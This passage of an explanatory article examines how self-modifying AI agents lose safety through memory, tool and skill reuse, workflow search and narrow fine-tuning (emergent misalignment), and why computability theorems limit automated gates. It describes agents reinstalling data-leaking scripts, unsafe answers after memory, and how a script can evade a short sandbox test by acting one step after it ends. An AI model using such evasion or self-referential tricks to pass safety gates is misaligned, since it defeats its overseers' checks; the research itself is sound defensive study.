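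A rule would work better here than relying on a model to detect suspicious code. Shao and colleagues recommend running all outside code on an isolated machine with no access to customer data, which a company can do without knowing what the code does.

### Rearranging the workflow

AFlow is a program that searches for a better sequence of steps for an agent to follow. It started from a single step in which the model Qwen2.5-72B answered a coding question, and raised accuracy from 81.6 to 93.3 percent over 20 rounds of changes. The best workflow generated three answers independently and then combined them. The workflow looked harmless, but refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

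Shao and colleagues found that the final step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. A refusal contains little detail, so it presumably tended to lose to an answer with a program in it. A rough calculation fits this explanation. If the model refuses 36.3 percent of the time, the probability that three independent attempts are all refusals is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

so a final step that always passed over refusals would leave a refusal rate of about 4.8 percent. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the closeness to 5.6 percent may be partly luck.

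No rule about a single step would have caught this failure, because writing an answer and choosing the best of three are both harmless. The telephone services had a similar problem, since each worked alone but they conflicted when combined. Someone who understood the mechanism could have required the system to refuse whenever any of the three attempts was a refusal, but few people would have seen a reason for that rule beforehand. Repeating the safety test on the whole workflow would have been much easier, and it would have revealed the fall, which was far too large to miss.

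### How much the fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these failures. They gave the retrained model extra safety training on 1,000 examples. They told the agent with memory to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. In the final step of the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After the change | With the remedy |
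|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights | Safe answers on HarmBench (7B base model) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious software | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe answers in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious software | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered about 70 percent of a fairly small loss, while the instructions recovered only about a quarter of much larger ones. The memory instruction didn't reduce the coding agent's performance, since the agent still solved 60 percent of its programming problems. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed scanning each tool when the agent saves it and checking it again when the agent reuses it, but they didn't test this.

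Nothing enforces these instructions, so they aren't strictly rules. The agent reads them along with the rest of its prompt and may not follow them.

### Newer models and later experiments

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. The two teams share several members, so this was not an independent replication.

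In the customer-service cases, ten of the models gave unsafe answers at most 10 percent of the time without memories and at least 90 percent of the time with them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both went from 0 to 100 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in the 40 cases, so the failure isn't inevitable. In sales, the other ten models gave unsafe answers in 40 to 80 percent of cases even without memories, so memory explains only part of their unsafe answers there.

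Reusing tools ended unsafely in 24 to 56 percent of cases, and the models accepted 82 to 95 percent of the GitHub projects with hidden malicious code. A safety reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of these projects from 95.0 to 2.7 percent but left Seed-OSS-36B's at 89 percent. In the memory experiment, a similar instruction removed all of GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but none in customer service. An owner can't assume that a safety instruction that works for one model or task will work for another.

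Self-modification can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the files that guide their behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks hidden in web pages. Between one and six fewer attacks succeeded than before, depending on the model. This may be because security was a popular topic on Moltbook.

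Later in 2026, Mao, Zhao and colleagues, in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, traced how harmful *skills*, the written procedures that an agent saves for reuse, pass from one task to another. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a programmer's private settings file to an outside address, and the agent saves this as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. All 21 combinations of agents and learning methods saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. When the earlier tasks were harmless too, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent.

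A company could easily have written a rule against this leak in advance by forbidding any script to send the settings file outside the company. Fixed rules also did well when Mao and colleagues compared defences on one of the agents. With no defence, 21.3 percent of the tasks in the new session ended in harm. SecureClaw, a product that applies rule-based security settings to the agent, cut this to 4.7 percent. The researchers' own method, SafeEvolve, scores each skill for risk when the agent saves it and uses that score when the agent retrieves it. It cut the figure to 4.0 percent.

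Each defence was tested on only 150 tasks, so the two differed by a single task. The agent still completed 60.0 percent of its legitimate work with SecureClaw, compared with 40.7 percent with SafeEvolve and 52.0 percent with a version designed to preserve more useful skills. But data leaks are a familiar danger, which gives rules an advantage they wouldn't have against a new kind of failure.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could change themselves with matching assistants that could not, using GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers searched for safety tests that only the self-changing assistant would fail. Over all 3,435 attempts in the search, the self-changing assistants failed 32.2 percent of the time and the others 24.3 percent. This gap may be larger than in ordinary use, because the search kept revising tasks to draw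 out failures. On the 720 tests in the final set, the self-changing assistants failed 43.9 percent and the others failed none, but that zero reflects how the researchers chose the tests.

One of these assistants changed a tool to hide private details only on request instead of by default. A rule requiring this setting to stay on would be easy to write, but only for someone who knew the setting existed.

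None of these studies estimates how often such failures happen in deployment. The researchers designed their tasks to provoke failures and often tested only a few dozen cases, and companies have since replaced many of the models. AI models also did most of the judging, but that is probably a smaller problem. In Shao and colleagues' memory experiment, human experts' counts of unsafe answers differed from the AI judge's by at most two out of 40 for any model.

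### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

The training data in the Absolute-Zero experiment was harmless, but flawed data can have stranger effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in areas that had nothing to do with programming. This showed that fine-tuning on a narrow domain can make a model broadly *misaligned*, meaning that its aims or behaviour conflict with what people want from it. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

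Liu and colleagues produced a similar effect in four models by training them on examples that contained errors in mathematics, code or medicine. They measured dishonesty by checking whether a model, under pressure, contradicted its earlier answer to a neutral question. The training made the models more dishonest, and subtle errors often had as large an effect as severe ones.

The researchers also mixed wrong medical answers into clean training data. When wrong answers made up only 1 percent of the data, the dishonesty rate was still about 30 points higher than the original model's for Qwen3-235B and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. The original models had not been fine-tuned, so training on the clean data may account for part of the rise.

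The leading explanation is that a model already has an internal representation of a badly behaved character, or persona, and that narrow training activates it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this directly. A neural network represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers identified a small set of directions among those numbers that correspond to the persona. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment without fine-tuning.

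Soligo and colleagues suggest that training leads to bad behavior in general because this is easier to learn than bad behavior in only one narrow area.

Other researchers are less sure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause an open question and points out that the measured rates shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but in their experiments this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

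A rule about training data could have prevented some of this. Scanning software can find many known weaknesses in code, so a company could require training code to pass a scan before fine-tuning. But an engineer who wrote that rule would have been thinking about code quality, and might well have waived it for a model that would never write code. Software also can't reliably recognise a subtly wrong medical answer, and one such answer in a hundred was enough to matter.

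A broad safety test after fine-tuning would have caught the original effect, but it may miss later forms of it. Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that remedies such as diluting the bad data or fine-tuning again on harmless data can hide the misalignment from general tests. The misalignment still appears on prompts that resemble the original training examples, so a tester has to know what was in the training data to find it.

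Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) may have found another way to choose the test questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If an agent picks its own training examples, its owner should at least record them and build some of the tests from that record.

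## Can a finite set of rules recognise every safe program?

The tests and rules that would have caught those failures all depended on somebody expecting the problem. A more general gate might not need anyone to foresee it. Each time the shop's agent wrote a new script, the gate would analyse the code to determine whether it could ever make a forbidden payment. The gate would be sound, meaning it blocked every dangerous script, and complete, meaning it approved every safe one.

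For programs in general, no finite set of rules can recognise every safe one. This limit goes back to a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s, and several researchers have since applied it to AI. The most detailed application is Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which works out what kinds of requirement a rulebook can check and how much it must miss. The mathematics is solid, but it rules out less than the paper's title may suggest.

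### Why no program can tell which programs will stop

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

Suppose a program D, given any program and input, always finished and correctly answered "stops" or "runs forever". A program is text, so it can be used as an input, even to itself. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p and uses D to find out what p does when given its own text. G goes into an endless loop if D answers "stops", and stops if D answers "runs forever".

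When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is wrong in both cases, so D can't exist.

We can still tell that some programs will stop, such as ten lines of code with no loop. The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program.

Running a program for long enough will prove that it stops, if it does, but the fact that it hasn't stopped yet proves very little. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a machine with five working states, discovered in 1989, that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. An observer who gave up after 47 million steps and concluded that it would never stop would have been wrong.

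A procedure can confirm that many programs run forever, but no procedure can do this for every program that does. If one could, a programmer could run it alongside the program in question. Either the program would stop or the procedure would confirm that it never will, so the two together would decide whether any given program stops, as D was supposed to.

Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may search forever when given a program outside the set. The set of programs that stop is confirmable, but the set of programs that run forever is not.

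### From stopping to safety

Alfonseca and colleagues turned this into a result about harm in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021. For any computation, one can write a script that runs the computation and then does something forbidden, such as paying €5,000 to a stranger. The computation only manipulates numbers and can't pay anyone, so the script is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A gate that correctly judged every such script would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

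It is a theorem that no finite set of rules can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from it that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds. To reach that conclusion, they also assume that the machine can run any computation, and they count it as contained only if a control procedure blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out a procedure that blocks too much, which might still keep people safe. Alfonseca and colleagues object to total isolation because people would lose the benefits of the machine. That concern is reasonable, but it is about the machine's usefulness rather than whether it can be contained.

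*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the limit from harm to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can correctly decide it for all programs. Examples include whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses an argument of this kind to show that no procedure can certify general intelligence both soundly and completely.

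The proof uses the same trick. A program that runs forever without doing anything visible either has the property in question or doesn't. Let q be a program for which the answer is different. A script can silently run some computation and, if the computation ends, behave exactly like q. If the computation never ends, the script behaves like the silent program. Deciding whether the script has the property would then reveal whether the computation ends.

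Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A gate can easily check whether a script is under 200 lines long or contains the word "payment".

### What evidence can and cannot confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gate that may read the code and run it for as long as it likes. The gate has two rulebooks, one for programs it may allow and one for programs it must refuse. Every verdict needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program breaks a prohibition could be the number of steps after which it does so. Certificates can be arbitrarily long and take arbitrarily long to find. Under these terms, a rulebook can describe exactly the confirmable sets.

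Three requirements serve as test cases. The program must never perform a forbidden action. It must not reveal a secret, so its published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it receives. It must eventually answer every request.

| Requirement | Can a rulebook confirm every breach? | Can a rulebook confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
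| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row follows from Alfonseca and colleagues' construction. Running a program will eventually expose any forbidden action, but confirming that every safe program is safe would require confirming that every endless computation never ends.

For the requirement to keep a secret, Pérez-Acle builds two scripts around a computation. The first runs the computation and then publishes the secret. It keeps the secret exactly when the computation never ends, so a rulebook can't confirm every script that complies. The second publishes a zero immediately if the secret is 0, but runs the computation first if the secret is 1. If the computation never ends, one report contains a zero and the other stays empty, so anyone who could see the whole of both reports could tell the secrets apart. This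 script leaks exactly when the computation never ends, so a rulebook can't confirm every script that leaks either. The result assumes that observers see what a program publishes but not when, and that they can't tell a stopped program from a slow one.

The same problem arises in recognising every script that answers all its requests and in recognising every script that doesn't. Suppose a script receives customer number n, runs the computation for n steps and answers only if the computation hasn't finished by then. This script answers every customer exactly when the computation never ends. Another script runs the whole computation before answering anybody, so it leaves customers unanswered exactly when the computation never ends. The shop faces this problem when it promises that every customer with a valid claim will eventually get a refund.

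Pérez-Acle then identifies everything a rulebook can confirm about visible behaviour. A set of programs is confirmable exactly when a machine can generate a list of finite records such that the programs in the set are those whose behaviour begins with one of the records. A program in the set must therefore qualify through a finite amount of behaviour on finitely many inputs. It must also still belong if it goes on to do more, because its behaviour still begins with the same record.

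"Has made a forbidden payment" meets both conditions. "Never makes a forbidden payment" fails the first, because a program that has done nothing wrong so far can still make one. "Answers every customer" fails the second, because no finite record covers all possible customers. The difficulty extends to every requirement that allows some programs and forbids others. Any such requirement must either allow or forbid the silent program, and no rulebook can confirm every program in the same group as the silent one, because a program that has done nothing yet may still act.

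Pérez-Acle recommends wording requirements so that a program complies by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This advice is useful but narrow. The shop could run a script on order 4,711 to confirm that, for that order, it writes to the log before its first payment. But the shop would probably want the same assurance for every order the script might handle, and then the second condition fails again.

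Much of this reorganises known mathematics, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. The proof for forbidden actions comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, and the test for what evidence can confirm closely parallels the classical Rice–Shapiro theorem. The main additions are treating the two rulebooks separately and measuring how near the missing programs are.

### A safe program that the rulebook must miss

To construct a missing program, Pérez-Acle uses *Kleene's recursion theorem*, which guarantees that a program can work with its own complete text. It may seem impossible for a text to contain itself, but an English instruction can do it:

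Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will produce the instruction itself. Programs can do the same. For any program x, let fill(x) be the text of a new program that runs x with x's own text as its input. Suppose a programmer wants a program that performs some task on its own text. The programmer writes a program A that takes a text x, computes fill(x) and performs the task on the result. The program they want is then

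q = fill(A)

When q runs, it runs A on A's text. A computes fill(A), which is the text of q, and performs the task on it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice a program can often read its own file. The theorem means that taking this access away wouldn't stop a program from obtaining its own text.

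Any sound rulebook for safe programs includes a verifier that checks whether a certificate is valid for a given program. We can write a program q that goes through all possible certificates one by one and uses the verifier to check whether each is valid for q itself. If q finds one that is, it performs the forbidden action.

Suppose the rulebook accepts q. Then a valid certificate exists, q eventually finds it and q performs the forbidden action. The rulebook has accepted an unsafe program, which contradicts its soundness. So a sound rulebook can't accept q. The search therefore never succeeds, q never performs the forbidden action, and q is safe. If the verifier's code is n bits long, the length of q is

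n + c

where c is the fixed length of the code that does the searching and refers to q's own text. Every sound rulebook of n bits therefore misses a safe program of about n bits, and an engineer can write that program down.

Pérez-Acle did this for four simple certifiers between 64 and 409 characters long. One accepted only programs whose text didn't contain the forbidden operation, and another accepted programs that stopped within 1,000 steps without performing it. The extra code was 938 to 949 characters long, so "about n bits" is a good description only for larger rulebooks. None of the certifiers accepted the program written against it, and none of these programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

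An engineer can add a special rule that accepts q, but the new rulebook will miss another safe program. The list of exceptions can never be complete, because if a rulebook missed only finitely many safe programs, the engineer could add them all by name and get a complete rulebook, which the halting argument rules out.

Still, anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can conclude from the proof that q is safe. The theorem limits what any one fixed rulebook can accept, but it doesn't imply that humans can't know whether a particular program is safe.

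### The Goldbach program

The program q is rather artificial, because nobody would write it except to defeat a rulebook. Pérez-Acle gives a more natural example, based on Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. For example, 4 is 2 + 2, 10 is 3 + 7 and 20 is 3 + 17. The program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looks for two primes that add up to each, and performs the forbidden action if it finds a number with no such pair.

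The program would take only a few lines, and any programmer could understand it. But it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gate that certified it would have proved the conjecture.

Testing doesn't settle the question. In Pérez-Acle's longest test, of a million steps, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and did nothing forbidden. Other researchers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. The test does work when an exception lies within the range it covers. When Pérez-Acle replaced the conjecture with the false claim that every square is below one million, the test caught the program at step 1,001.

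Goldbach's conjecture was still open in late 2026. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics that year placed it among problems generally considered out of reach of current methods. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version in September, in which each of the two numbers must have an odd number of prime factors but needn't be prime. This isn't enough to certify the program, because numbers such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 meet the weaker condition without being prime.

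If an AI system proves the full conjecture, the shop can add the proof to its rulebook and accept the program. Any particular hard example may be resolved this way. The general theorem would still hold, because the larger rulebook would still fail to recognise a safe program built from its own verifier.

Somebody would also have to check that the proof was of the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This version used a form of subtraction that never goes below zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. As a result, 3 + 3 passed as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof was valid for the statement as written and passed all six of the software's checks, but the solution was wrong for 999,997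 of the 999,998 numbers that Karazoupis examined.

### What a time limit changes

Real scripts don't run forever. The shop could stop every script after T steps and require only that it do nothing forbidden before then. Whether a script meets this requirement is decidable, because the gate can run it for T steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where payments have no real effect, and check whether it does anything forbidden.

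A gate that reads the code might hope to reach the same verdict much faster. Pérez-Acle proves that it can't always do so. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own text with the limit T and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict is "safe", it performs the forbidden action. If the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. A checker whose verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must be so slow on this program that the time limit runs out first. Assuming that one program can simulate another efficiently, its running time on this program is at least

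T / c

for all large T, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. The program itself is short, because apart from a fixed part it only has to contain the number T. A limit of a billion steps takes about 30 bits to write down.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One ran each program for the full limit and was right every time. The other seven took shortcuts, such as running the program for half the limit, searching its text for the forbidden operation or always answering "safe". Each of the seven was wrong at every limit about the program written to defeat it.

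A checker that always gives a correct verdict can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox. A checker that is much faster on every program must therefore get some programs wrong or leave some undecided.

Because real computers have limited memory, a checker can in principle escape the original theorem, but the check can take impractically long. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so after that many steps it must have repeated one and entered a loop. Running the program for 2ᵐ steps therefore reveals everything it can ever do. But when m = 100, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any computer could get through. Pérez-Acle's bound means that every checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for at least some of these programs. The checker also needs more memory than the programs it checks.

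### Building AI that always stops

Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. They agree that no method can judge an arbitrary AI system, but engineers don't have to build arbitrary systems. They can combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed restricted programs as useless for a superintelligence, which would need a general-purpose programming language and input from the whole world. This objection isn't decisive, because engineers can also write a program of a simple, checkable form in a general-purpose language.

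Stopping is the property that Melo and colleagues most want to build in. An ordinary neural network already stops after a single calculation, because data passes through a fixed number of layers. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and in principle someone could check the network's output for each. Melo and colleagues admit that this is intractable. A complaint of 500 characters has about 4,000 bits, which gives roughly 10¹²⁰⁴ possible complaints.

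They therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A program called a judge decides whether the output is acceptable for the given input and, if it isn't, replaces it with a harmless standard answer. The shop could send "An employee will contact you" instead of an unapproved promise of money. This works with any model that always produces an output, although somebody still has to write the judge. A judge that examined one payment at a time would miss the three refunds of €150 for the same order.

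An agent loses the guarantee of finishing because it runs its model in a loop. Developers normally limit the length of each answer, but the agent can call the model any number of times. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the whole process after a fixed number of steps. They also describe a reward function with a penalty that grows over time until stopping is always the better choice. The counter is a much stronger guarantee, provided the agent can't edit it. The penalty works only if the agent chooses whatever earns the most reward.

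Melo and colleagues also claim that if engineers can be sure a system stops, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, runs some computation for n steps, and outputs 1 if the computation has ended and 0 otherwise. The program stops on every input, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when the computation never ends, so no method can decide for all programs of this kind whether the output is always 0. Melo and colleagues' network avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length, but an agent whose memory can grow without limit does not avoid it.

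The number of steps also has to be manageable. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit, compared with 2 to the power of a million for a system with a million bits of memory. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take a million computers, each performing a billion steps per second, about 38 years. Stopping makes it possible to check a system, but they are clear that a system that stops isn't necessarily a good one.

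### When the rules are in ordinary language

Some developers give an AI model written principles and train it to judge its own answers by them. Anthropic's *constitutional AI* is the best-known example. A machine has to interpret these principles before it can check anything, so they aren't a rulebook in the strict sense. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studied a simplified version of that task with a finite number of interpretations.

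In Young's example, an AI system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" could mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" could mean avoiding falsehoods or correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. The example also has two constraints. A system that gives users what they request needs a record of the conversation, and one that corrects misconceptions must put users' best interests first. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints, so the principles have a consistent interpretation.

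With n ambiguous terms there are 2ⁿ combinations. Young proves that deciding whether any of them is consistent is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which the task is to make a set of clauses true by setting variables to true or false. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term and each clause becomes a constraint, so a method that always solved Young's problem quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

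Young infers that an AI system that answers complex questions within seconds can't be fully verifying its interpretation, and that constitutional AI must rely on approximations. The second claim is very plausible, but the proof gives it limited support. Twenty ambiguous terms have about a million combinations of meanings, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly. A developer could also look for a consistent interpretation once and reuse it for every answer. And the theorem is about whether the principles are consistent with each other, not whether a particular refund is "helpful", which is probably harder to put in a form that a machine can check.

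### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

All these theorems are about the worst case. To see what happens with ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, with 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe.

Running the programs for a short time exposed most of the unsafe ones. A test of eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but 30.2 percent of those with 24. The highest miss rate fell to 2.9 percent with 16 steps and 0.2 percent with 32. A test of 64 steps missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle couldn't classify as safe or unsafe.

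A longer test doesn't fix every error, however. When Pérez-Acle tested whether programs kept a secret, even the longest tests wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the programs that did. All the errors in the tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps came from programs that published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other.

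Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", which is clearly right for random programs. But the programs that people and AI agents write are not random, and some delay their actions for ordinary reasons. The drug pump in NIST's recall data failed only after 31 days, and nobody had designed it to fool a test.

Deliberately fooling a short test is also easy and doesn't require the recursion theorem. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3. With d = 63, that is step 129, one step after a 128-step test ends. An agent that wanted to get a script past the gate, or a customer who tricked it into writing one, would only need to know roughly how long the test ran.

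### A list of programs that the gate can safely accept

The shop doesn't need a verdict on every possible program. It needs the gate to accept the scripts that it relies on and to refuse everything dangerous. Pérez-Acle expresses this with three sets of programs. O contains those that the gate is obliged to accept, P contains all those that comply with the requirement, and A contains those that the gate actually accepts. The gate does its job if

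O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that everything in O is also in A, and everything in A is also in P. A gate that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when there is a decidable set A that fits between the other two. If the gate may leave some scripts waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. The gate is sound but needn't be complete, because it may reject programs that are in P but not in O.

Suppose the shop's agent needs to write scripts that look up parcels. The shop could accept only scripts that contact the courier's website, repeat any step at most 100 times and use a short list of simple commands. A gate can check all this from the script's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. The list of commands has to be strict because, in many programming languages, a script can assemble a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces while it runs. A gate that only searched for the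 word "payment" would miss such a command.

Linux uses a gate of this type for eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Its verifier checks each program before it runs and accepts only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle's theorem implies that the verifier must reject some safe programs. In another approach, *proof-carrying code*, programmers must supply a proof of safety with each program for the gate to check.

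A conservative list can reject a large share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for all possible systems of three to five states, which are small enough to classify exactly. The simplest list for safety accepts only systems in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. It accepted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. For keeping a secret, the acceptance rate of a similar list fell from 35.3 to 10.9 percent. These were the crudest possible lists, and a better one would accept more. The loss also matters less when an AI agent writes the programs, because the agent can often rewrite a rejected safe script in a form that the gate accepts.

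Ethereum, a network for running programs that handle digital money, changes the requirement instead. Each transaction has a budget of *gas*, which pays for every step of computation, and stops when the gas runs out. The network therefore never has to determine whether a program would stop by itself. Whether a program finishes within its budget has an exact answer, but finding it requires running the program, as the theorem about time limits suggests. The budget also guarantees only that the program stops, and a program can do a lot of damage before then.

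A conservative list fails if the shop promises its agent that it will run every safe script. The list would then have to contain every safe script and no unsafe ones, which no checkable list can do. The shop can avoid this problem by deciding which kinds of script it needs, such as parcel look-ups and address checks, and having an employee review any others.

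## Can a check on one modification guarantee the modifications that follow?

A list of approved script types lets the shop judge one script at a time, but an agent that keeps changing itself produces a chain of versions, each proposing the next. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a change to itself every week, and a gate installs the new version only if it is better. The shop would like to check the gate once and then rely on it for years, without an employee reading every update.

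*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. It also shows how a gate that makes no mistakes by its own measure can approve a series of updates that each make the agent worse. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody can certify a system's lasting safety until it has stopped changing in substance. That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem behind it, and a fairly ordinary design avoids it.

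### An update that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues treat the current agent as a program p and the proposed update as another program q. Each program has a true score J, which reflects how good it is and may be impossible to compute. The gate V takes both programs as input and must always return either V(p, q) = 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". It is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

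The proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current agent p outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now suppose somebody writes an update q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- if V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0;
- if V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can use its own text in this way, and q always halts because the gate always halts. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

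Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof also produces the update that defeats the gate. The proof works for any true score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one program scores higher than another.

A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

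### Why searching, randomness and secrecy don't restore the guarantee

An easier task than judging every possible update is to search a list of proposals and pick an improvement whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated searcher can always do this either, even if it can read the program that generates the list. They construct a list that starts with an update q, followed only by copies of the current agent p. The update q outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't. If the searcher picks q, it makes a mistake, because q is then no better than p. Picking a copy of p is also a mistake, because a copy is no improvement. If the searcher picks nothing, it misses q, which would have been an improvement.

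A gate that tosses coins can't always finish and be wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, even though q can't predict the tosses. Suppose such a gate existed. For each pair, it could use only finitely many sequences of tosses, so an ordinary program could try them all, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would never be wrong, but the first proof showed that no such program can exist.

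Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to construct q, but q still exists, so the gate still isn't sound and complete for all programs. Secrecy may still be useful, because the shop's agent is unlikely to find q by chance, and Moser and colleagues describe hiding as a defence against a specific attacker. Secrecy weakens with use, because each acceptance or rejection gives the proposer some information about the gate. A gate that stores earlier proposals has the same limit, since each state of its memory has its own q.

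The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a fixed program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the exemption doesn't show that people judge updates better. An employee who reads a long and complicated q may not know what it will do, and someone who knows the employee's habits could tailor an update to those habits.

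### Limits that make the problem solvable

The guarantee comes back if the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and considers a limited number of them. Let T be the number of steps allowed for testing a program, B the number of proposals, and T_E the number of steps allowed for producing each proposal. The searcher tests the current agent, then produces and tests the candidates one by one, and returns the first with a higher measured score. Ignoring the overhead of simulation, this takes at most

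T + B × (T_E + T)

steps. With a million steps for each limit and 100 proposals, that is 201 million steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer. The searcher never returns a candidate that fails to raise the measured score. It also finds one that does raise it whenever there is one among the B proposals and the proposals arrive in time.

The troublesome q no longer works. To get the verdict, it would have to run the searcher, which runs candidates for up to T steps and so needs more than T steps in total. The test ends before q can answer, so q scores 0. This is consistent with Pérez-Acle's result on time limits, because the searcher runs the whole test rather than predicting its outcome.

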